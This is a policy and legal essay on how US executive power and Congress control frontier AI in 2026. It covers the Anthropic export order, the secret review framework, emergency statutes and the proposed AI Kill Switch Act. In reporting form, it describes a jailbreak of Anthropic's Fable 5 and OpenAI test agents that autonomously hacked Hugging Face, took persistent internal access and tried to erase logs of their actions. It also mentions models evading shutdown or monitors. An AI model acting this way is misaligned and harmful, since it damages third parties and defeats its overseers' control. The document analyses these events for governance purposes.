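Thompson's claim is about what a state would tolerate, but officials used similar reasoning to defend the president's authority. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth said that the commander in chief and the American people "alone" would determine the future of the armed forces. After the D.C. Circuit's April order, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, posted that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the Department of War, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. According to America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*,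 the only outside group to file a brief for the government in that court argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the people.

None of these statements gives Congress a role. They combine the conclusion that a company should not decide how the military uses AI with the conclusion that the president should, but someone can accept the first and reject the second. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, so it could require human approval for lethal strikes or restrict the use of AI to analyse Americans' data. Luckey's appeal to elected government supports such laws as much as it supports presidential control, because members of Congress are elected too.

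Under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, the military would still have to obey the law, but executive branch lawyers usually decide what the law permits, and much of the work is classified. Where Congress has not legislated, the clause allows any use the president's officials choose. Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date is a good reason for Congress to update it. A company's usage policy is a poor substitute for legislation, because the company can change it at will and the government can buy from another company.

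Congress had a small formal role in the dispute through the notices that section 3252 requires, but Hegseth's six letters left out the explanation that would have made them useful. He had time to provide it, since the negotiations had lasted for months and he gave the Pentagon up to six more months to stop using Claude.

In June 2026 the administration issued a national security memorandum on AI that also deals with the chain of command. A presidential memorandum can set rules for officials and officers about who may give which orders, but it can do little to restrain the president, who can change or withdraw it without asking Congress.

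The Pentagon's measures relied on the government's power as a customer, which matters most to companies that want to sell to the government or its contractors. That same month, the administration turned to export law, which can also affect a company's sales to other customers.

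## The June 2026 export order and government review of new models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new AI models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had switched off its two strongest models for every customer worldwide. The order and the letter rest on different legal powers, and Congress did not vote on either. Together they gave the administration influence over when American companies could release their best models.

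### Executive Order 14409

The order was a response to a jump in AI's hacking ability. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that reportedly found security flaws human researchers had missed for decades, and offered it only to the government and a few dozen selected companies. Officials then argued for weeks over how compulsory a review of such models should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

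The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered, and must consult the national cyber director and other officials but does not need their agreement. Because the test is classified, a company may have to ask the government whether its model is covered. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

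The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30-day period ends when the partners receive the model, which is earlier than public release, although press reports often describe it as a wait before public release.

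Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This promise is narrower than it sounds because Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also gives no one the right to enforce the order in court, so a company could not sue officials for breaking the promise.

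In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order never defines a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary review has gaps if a major developer declines to take part. The test also measures only hacking ability, so a model would not be covered just because it could help somebody make a biological weapon.

### The letter of 12 June

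A few days before the letter, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that the company believed made it safe for the public. The is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

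Under the rule, access to Fable depended on a person's citizenship and residence status, which an online service does not normally know. The rule allowed access for an American in Paris but not for a French exchange student in Boston. Anthropic could not tell such customers apart that evening, so it cut off both. It later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship information.

The order would have excluded some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that a rule like this locks most of the engineers at American labs out of their own best models, because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules do not treat as foreign.

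The problem was a possible "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Someone who jailbroke Fable might get Mythos's hacking abilities without being one of the selected partners. The two sides described the danger very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. By his account, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak, and Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and they turned to export controls only when the company refused.

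In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic conceded that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and argued that if a narrow one justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model.

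Later events support parts of both accounts. According to SecurityBrief US, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, so there was something to fix. But the filter also makes Fable more likely to refuse ordinary coding and debugging, as one would expect if the "attack" looked much like normal software repair. Neither fact settles how dangerous the jailbreak was. What triggered the order is also disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a rival claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

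### Who reviewed the decision

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally help review companies' applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no such review had preceded the letter to Anthropic and that none was required. When a Democratic member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, according to S&P Global (2026), but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within Commerce.

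Four members of the House, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem first, and who in the administration would decide when to restore access. It is striking that legislators had to ask the last question six days into a worldwide ban on a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use.

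The ban ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reports that Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

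So a dispute over one jailbreak ended with the government having a continuing role in Anthropic's releases. Anthropic agreed to these terms while its best products were off the market. It may have been willing to accept most of them anyway, since it had already let officials test Fable for weeks before the launch.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly, but for narrower purposes. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a typical letter requires a chip company to seek a licence before selling to particular Chinese customers who may be involved in weapons work. The letters are private, and a public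 rule often follows.

Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. It cites a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern about military intelligence use. But it found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

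A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. But using Fable may not count as a release, because the user gets only an answer while the weights stay on the servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in 2016 that merely being able to access technology does not count as a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people cannot easily read. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export. In January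 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked the power. The bill is weaker evidence than the other points, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The government could argue that access to a model may eventually give away some of what its weights contain, because foreign laboratories can ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the replies, a method called distillation. But according to the essay, a skilled engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, and the regulations still exclude object code. Rozenshtein suggests a second argument, that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain the information someone needs to build a cyber weapon. But the letter named the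 two models and did not mention any particular kind of answer.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, before the letter was public, so he had to guess which provisions it used. The Harvard essay was written with access to the letter and called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". That judgement is better informed, but Anthropic has not tested it in court because it chose to negotiate instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later but did not give up his claim that he could impose them.

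### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still off the market. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

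OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), the company said it had shared the partners' names with the government, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

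GPT-5.6 was less dangerous than the request implied, according to OpenAI's own tests. The strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also admitted that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. A cautious official could therefore have accepted the results and still wanted a delay.

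CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, 2026) and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

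The delay lasted 13 days, which is short even for a software launch. More importantly, nobody outside the talks could tell what OpenAI had to do to end it. Because the administration denied that it was giving permission, it never had to publish reasons for withholding permission.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time and would not release it. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration was not obliged to broadcast everything unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with representatives of more than ten companies.

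Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed (its developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

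No single agency is in charge. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the business outlet Yicai, names Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as joint leaders. Shared leadership might stop one official from favouring a company, but it makes it harder for a company or a congressional committee to find out who is responsible for a delay.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them after release. The government can therefore review the strongest closed American models, but the framework gives it no way to stop people from downloading a comparable open one. The best open models are Chinese. According to a source in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), the framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, and China does not care about that. A 30-day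 review can still be worthwhile, because it gives banks and utilities time to fix their software before attackers get the same tools.

Smaller companies complained that they did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of left and right groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read it. The argument is strongest for small developers of closed models, which may have to plan launches around rules their competitors helped to draft. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

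### The charge of licensing without Congress

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, made the main case against the arrangement after the framework was finished. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. Those are the functions of a licensing system, which Congress never authorised. Because the partners are secret, he adds, a president could give an advanced model to only one political party before an election, or hold back a company's model while a competitor he had invested in went ahead.

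Conner has no evidence that either abuse has happened. He thinks OpenAI agreed to a limited release because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI might have agreed to some delay anyway. Axios's source said the company had been working with officials on the launch since before the export order.

Kessler gave better evidence for the charge. At the July hearing Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Kessler, who administers export controls, thus presented them as the penalty for staying out of a voluntary programme. The White House is right that no rule requires companies to get its permission, but a company that declines the review risks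 losing its foreign customers, and possibly all its customers, within hours.

Cooperating with the government did not guarantee protection either. Anthropic had shown it Fable before the launch and still received the letter. Unlike an ordinary licence, a completed voluntary review does not assure a company of what it may do.

Some official probably needed the power to act quickly. If Sacks's account was accurate, anyone with a Fable account could have gotten help attacking banks or power companies, and a vote in Congress would have come far too late. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the export controls, concede that the argument for them deserves a fair hearing. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the government's lack of both a trusted process for judging such risks and any remedy short of a shutdown. An official who believed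 the danger was real had few tools, and an export order was the fastest.

That justifies a temporary restriction but does not explain why the standards had to stay secret after the emergency, or why the department never published its reasons. Conner accepts that action on Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

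Anthropic's position is close to his. In an essay published days before the letter, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. When the order came, Anthropic repeated that officials should have a blocking power, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had reason to criticise the procedure, particularly while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, but it had asked for legal limits before the order was issued. Bills to create a blocking power are now before Congress.

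### A comparison with early nuclear control

The new arrangement resembles the early nuclear programme most closely in its secrecy and in the discretion it gives the executive. The NSA director uses a secret test to name covered models, much as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) decided which nuclear data it could safely release. The AI rules are more secret in one respect, because a small AI developer cannot read the threshold that decides whether its model is covered, or the framework that applies if it is. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the data was secret, but anyone could read the law's definition of Restricted Data and its penalties.

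Without ownership, the government is in a much weaker position than the AEC, which could withhold fissionable material from one user and supply it to another. Commerce could forbid Anthropic to serve foreigners, but it could not run the models itself. When the company turned them off, organisations that were using Mythos to repair their software lost a defensive tool. Two weeks later Lutnick began restoring access, starting with operators of critical infrastructure. The government needed the company's cooperation to benefit from the technology, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power even during the ban.

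Graylin and Rosenwasser draw a similar contrast, writing that a deployed commercial model "is not enriched uranium". Customers depend on it and will look elsewhere if Washington can cut it off overnight. They cite a Chinese company that released an open model the day after the order and advertised it as free of such restrictions. The company must have built the model earlier, so the order is a better explanation for the advertising than for the release. Still, foreign customers can download a substitute for an American model, an option that foreign buyers of American uranium did not have in 1946.

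Congress had a much larger part in nuclear control than in the export order, because it wrote the 1946 Act specifically for atomic energy. The export order took effect the same evening, under a law that Congress had passed in 2018 with other technologies in mind. The members who wrote to Lutnick had no right to information like the Joint Committee's.

The 1954 Act is the nearest nuclear precedent for licensing private AI companies. It made reactor licences compulsory, while Executive Order 14409 does not openly require anyone to hold a licence. But the Act also provided for public procedures and judicial review, which the AI framework lacks.

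## Emergency powers over AI and the AI Kill Switch Act

No American statute gives the government clear power to shut down a dangerous AI model, which helps explain why the Commerce Department used an export law against Anthropic in June 2026. In a worse crisis, a president could use the Defense Production Act (DPA), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) or powers he claims directly from the Constitution. Congress wrote the DPA for wartime production and IEEPA for foreign threats, and neither fits an American company that has lost control of its model.

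### The Defense Production Act

The DPA is in force, but most of it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the expiry date as 30 September. A stopgap spending measure moved it to 11 December, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that President Trump signed the measure on 2 September. In October his administration turned to the Act to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

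These dates matter in a crisis because Congress can miss them, as it did in autumn 2025, when the Act lapsed. The law firm Haynes Boone advised at the time that agencies could not issue new priority contracts, though they could arguably place new orders under existing ones. If an AI emergency had occurred in those weeks, the president would have lacked one of his main tools.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the Defense Production Act's main power over companies, Title I, lets the president make them accept federal contracts and fill those contracts first. He can do this without declaring an emergency if he judges it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", though for scarce materials he must make further findings. He could use Title I to make a cloud company lend its computers to engineers repairing a power grid.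 More controversially, he could try to make an AI developer supply a model on the government's terms, as Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic. In 2023, President Biden used the Act to make developers report on their largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

All these powers help the government obtain things, so none is a natural basis for making a company stop. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so he could not use the DPA to take over a data centre.

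Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that the Act, a law for mobilising industry in wartime, has become a general tool of presidential intervention in the economy. A House bill would restrict the use of Title I of the Act to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by August. The restriction would be weaker than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies.

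### IEEPA after the tariff ruling

IEEPA allows more direct interference with private business. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Biden declared such an emergency in August 2023 over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, and used it to restrict American investment there.

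On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. The majority reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. It left IEEPA's other powers intact, describing them as ways to sanction foreign actors or control domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce. A president can therefore still use IEEPA to ban dealings with a Chinese AI developer, and could perhaps use it to cut off an American developer's foreign customers.

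The government would find it much harder to use IEEPA to stop an American company from running its own model for Americans, because neither the threat nor the property would be mainly foreign. Government lawyers might get around this limit by pointing to the company's foreign investors, or to foreign spies trying to steal the weights. IEEPA also exempts most "informational materials". Two federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a company could argue that the exemption also covers a model's answers.

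Chief Justice Roberts went further than the majority, writing that a president who claims a power of vast economic importance must show that Congress clearly granted it, even under an emergency law. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

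The ruling also came late. Trump announced the first IEEPA tariffs in February 2025, and they stayed in effect while the case went through the courts. *Are Trump's "Fallback" Tariffs Legal?* (Harrell, 2026) describes how he turned to other statutes to recreate them after he lost. An AI company might win a similar case and still lose a year of business.

### The steel seizure case

A president without a suitable statute could claim that the Constitution itself lets him act. The main precedent is *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case on which Anthropic bases its separation-of-powers claim. Truman ordered the seizure in April 1952 to prevent a strike. The DPA still let the president requisition property at the time, but the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. The Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

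Courts now usually apply the test in Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Jackson put Truman's action in the weakest category because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with the problem. Five years earlier, Congress had also declined to include a general seizure power in its main labour law.

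An order to shut down an AI model would probably fall in the uncertain middle, because Congress has not legislated on such orders. The president's case would be stronger if a foreign government were using the model to attack the country, since presidents have long claimed the power to repel attacks. It would be weaker if he took over a company to use its models, which is close to what Truman did with the steel mills. A president would be in the weakest position if he ignored limits that Congress had set in a shutdown law. A bill that died in committee would do little to strengthen or weaken his case.

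Truman announced the seizure on 8 April, and the Court ruled on 2 June. That was fast for a court, but the government held the mills for nearly all of those eight weeks.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). No human had directed the attack. OpenAI explained in its technical report that the agents were trying to solve the tasks in the test.

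CyberScoop reports that OpenAI missed an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the company but the test continued. By 4 July, agents had given themselves a permanent account on an internal software service and could run commands through it. OpenAI took the service offline only when the service failed that day. It resumed testing on 7 July.

The attack on Hugging Face began two days later and ended on 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They still gained administrator control of several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours, Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that some models tried to delete or alter records of their actions.

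Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company that day without realising that the agents were its own. On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its internal systems and began revoking stolen credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and worked out what had happened. It took its first containment measures the same day and told the public on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the reports on the attack that OpenAI and two independent firms published on 26 August.

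OpenAI therefore detected the problem ten days after the attack began and six days after it ended. An order to stop the models on 9 July would probably have prevented the break-in, but no official knew there was anything to stop. Better monitoring and a duty to act on the June warning would have helped more than a faster decision in Washington.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites both the Hugging Face attack and the June export order. But the bill's text, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had drafted it before the public knew about the attack.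 Lieu also sponsors the bill to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons, which would keep the executive from starting something irreversible, whereas the AI bill would let the executive stop AI systems that are already running.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory that had spent billions on a model but sold nothing would not be covered at first. The homeland security secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so officials could widen or narrow the law's coverage considerably without another vote in Congress.

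Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The secretary would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. OpenAI could have met that deadline by reporting the Hugging Face attack in early August.

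#### When the government could give an order

The secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown or hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The broadest trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This trigger does not require harm, so it might cover an office assistant built on a frontier model that changes one of its own safety settings without permission.

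The power is narrow in one respect, because the secretary can use it only after an incident has happened. Lieu's office says the Kill Switch Act addresses the problem behind the June export order, but officials issued that order because they feared what someone might do with Anthropic's model. If the jailbreak had not yet caused serious damage, the secretary could not have used this power.

Whether the Hugging Face attack would count is also debatable. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they escaped. The bill describes red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so the better reading is that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents attacked a real company. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it still applied, but Congress could easily rule that out in the text.

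#### Who decides, and who can object

The homeland security secretary would give the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. The bill does not mention the president, but he appoints and can dismiss all these officials.

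An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm its compliance, which the government would then check. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the action and the company. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no deadline for the report.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that only just met the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the larger fine would be ruinous, but a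 company with a hundred times that revenue might be able to pay it for a while.

The required switch might not work when it is most needed. Semafor notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown mechanism. Switching off a company's own servers would not stop a copy running on someone else's. The requirement would still have some use, because most incidents will probably begin on computers the developer controls, as the July attack did.

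#### Where the bills stand

The Kill Switch Act has not become law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The same applies to the FRONTIER AI Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, Trahan said the July attack showed the catastrophic risk of going without "coherent federal standards". Moran also introduced a bill in June that would require developers to report safety incidents.

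### Whether AI makes emergencies permanent

A shutdown power may be less safe if the government uses it often, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein doubts that AI emergencies will be rare. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), he argues that emergency powers have been limited mainly because wars end and crises pass. He argues that AI lets foreign attackers keep probing power grids, banks and water systems at great speed and scale, so the threat would never pass.

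He imagines a foreign AI attack on American infrastructure. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the DPA and the Constitution, and the government's own AI begins to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack might be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place, ready for the next emergency. Congress reacts too late, secrecy hides the details, and the courts defer. The president's AI systems might even come to judge which threats count as emergencies.

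This argument is weakest on history, because the United States had permanent emergencies long before it had capable AI. Rozenshtein himself counts more than 40 national emergencies still in effect, and the first one under IEEPA dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that Congress has renewed the DPA, a Korean War law, at least 53 times. From 2001 to 2018, presidents used an IEEPA emergency to keep ordinary export controls in force because Congress had let the export law expire. AI will more plausibly give presidents more reasons to use powers that are already permanent.

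He also exaggerates how far courts defer. His October 2025 lecture used Trump's tariffs as an example of sweeping emergency power, but the Supreme Court struck them down four months later. Still, the tariffs lasted most of a year, and the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon in the Anthropic case.

The events of 2026 partly support him. The June export order had the kind of lasting effect he predicts, because Anthropic's commitments to the government outlasted it. But OpenAI and Hugging Face dealt with the July attack themselves, so an alarming incident need not give the president new powers.

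In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith questioned Rozenshtein about another part of his theory, that a president could use AI to apply their preferences throughout the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein replied that he would be content with the more modest claim that AI is the latest information technology to strengthen the presidency. He added that even a 10 per cent more powerful executive would matter. His argument about emergencies is also more convincing in this more modest form.

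### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

The Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after a model had misbehaved. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would let the government step in earlier, by blocking risky training. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators inside their companies. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

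Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had presented the government's case for the June export order, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to benefit itself. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic could afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a new competitor, and a block on training might preserve the current leaders' advantage. But the rules would apply to Anthropic too, and a law that benefits a company may still be necessary. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by exempting smaller developers and keeping the leading companies out of decisions about their rivals.

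More seriously, officials would have to predict what an untrained model could do, and the developer could not test the model to prove them wrong. That decision resembles granting a reactor construction permit under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 more than issuing an emergency order. Developers plan large training runs long in advance, so there would usually be time for hearings and judicial review.

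### Designing a power to stop

Nuclear history gives a good reason to treat the power to stop AI differently from the power to use it. In August 1945 Marshall halted the third atomic bomb with a handwritten note. If he had been wrong, the Army could have dropped the bomb a few days later, whereas nobody can undo a launch. A company can restart a model that officials shut down by mistake if it keeps the weights, as the Kill Switch Act would require. One official acting alone could reasonably have the power to stop a model, but an order to use one for mass surveillance or a cyberattack should need other people's consent too. Present law is closer to the reverse, since the DPA lets the president demand services on his own judgement but no statute clearly provides for a shutdown.

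Stopping a model can still do harm, as the loss of Mythos showed in June, and a hospital or power company might depend on a model even more heavily. Officials could also use the power to extract unrelated concessions from a company that wants its products back on sale. Once an incident had occurred, the Kill Switch Act would also let the secretary order a company to suspend a user whom the secretary considered likely to break the law or merely the company's terms of service. The order would have to be proportionate. Congress could further limit these powers by removing the reference to terms of service and forbidding officials to attach unrelated conditions when they lift an order.

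An expiry date would prevent an order from lasting just because nobody reconsidered it. Nuclear predelegation lasted for decades after Eisenhower introduced it. Rozenshtein suggests limiting emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them, though he expects presidents to veto such limits. Renewal can become routine, as it did with the DPA, so the rules for renewal matter as much as the expiry date.

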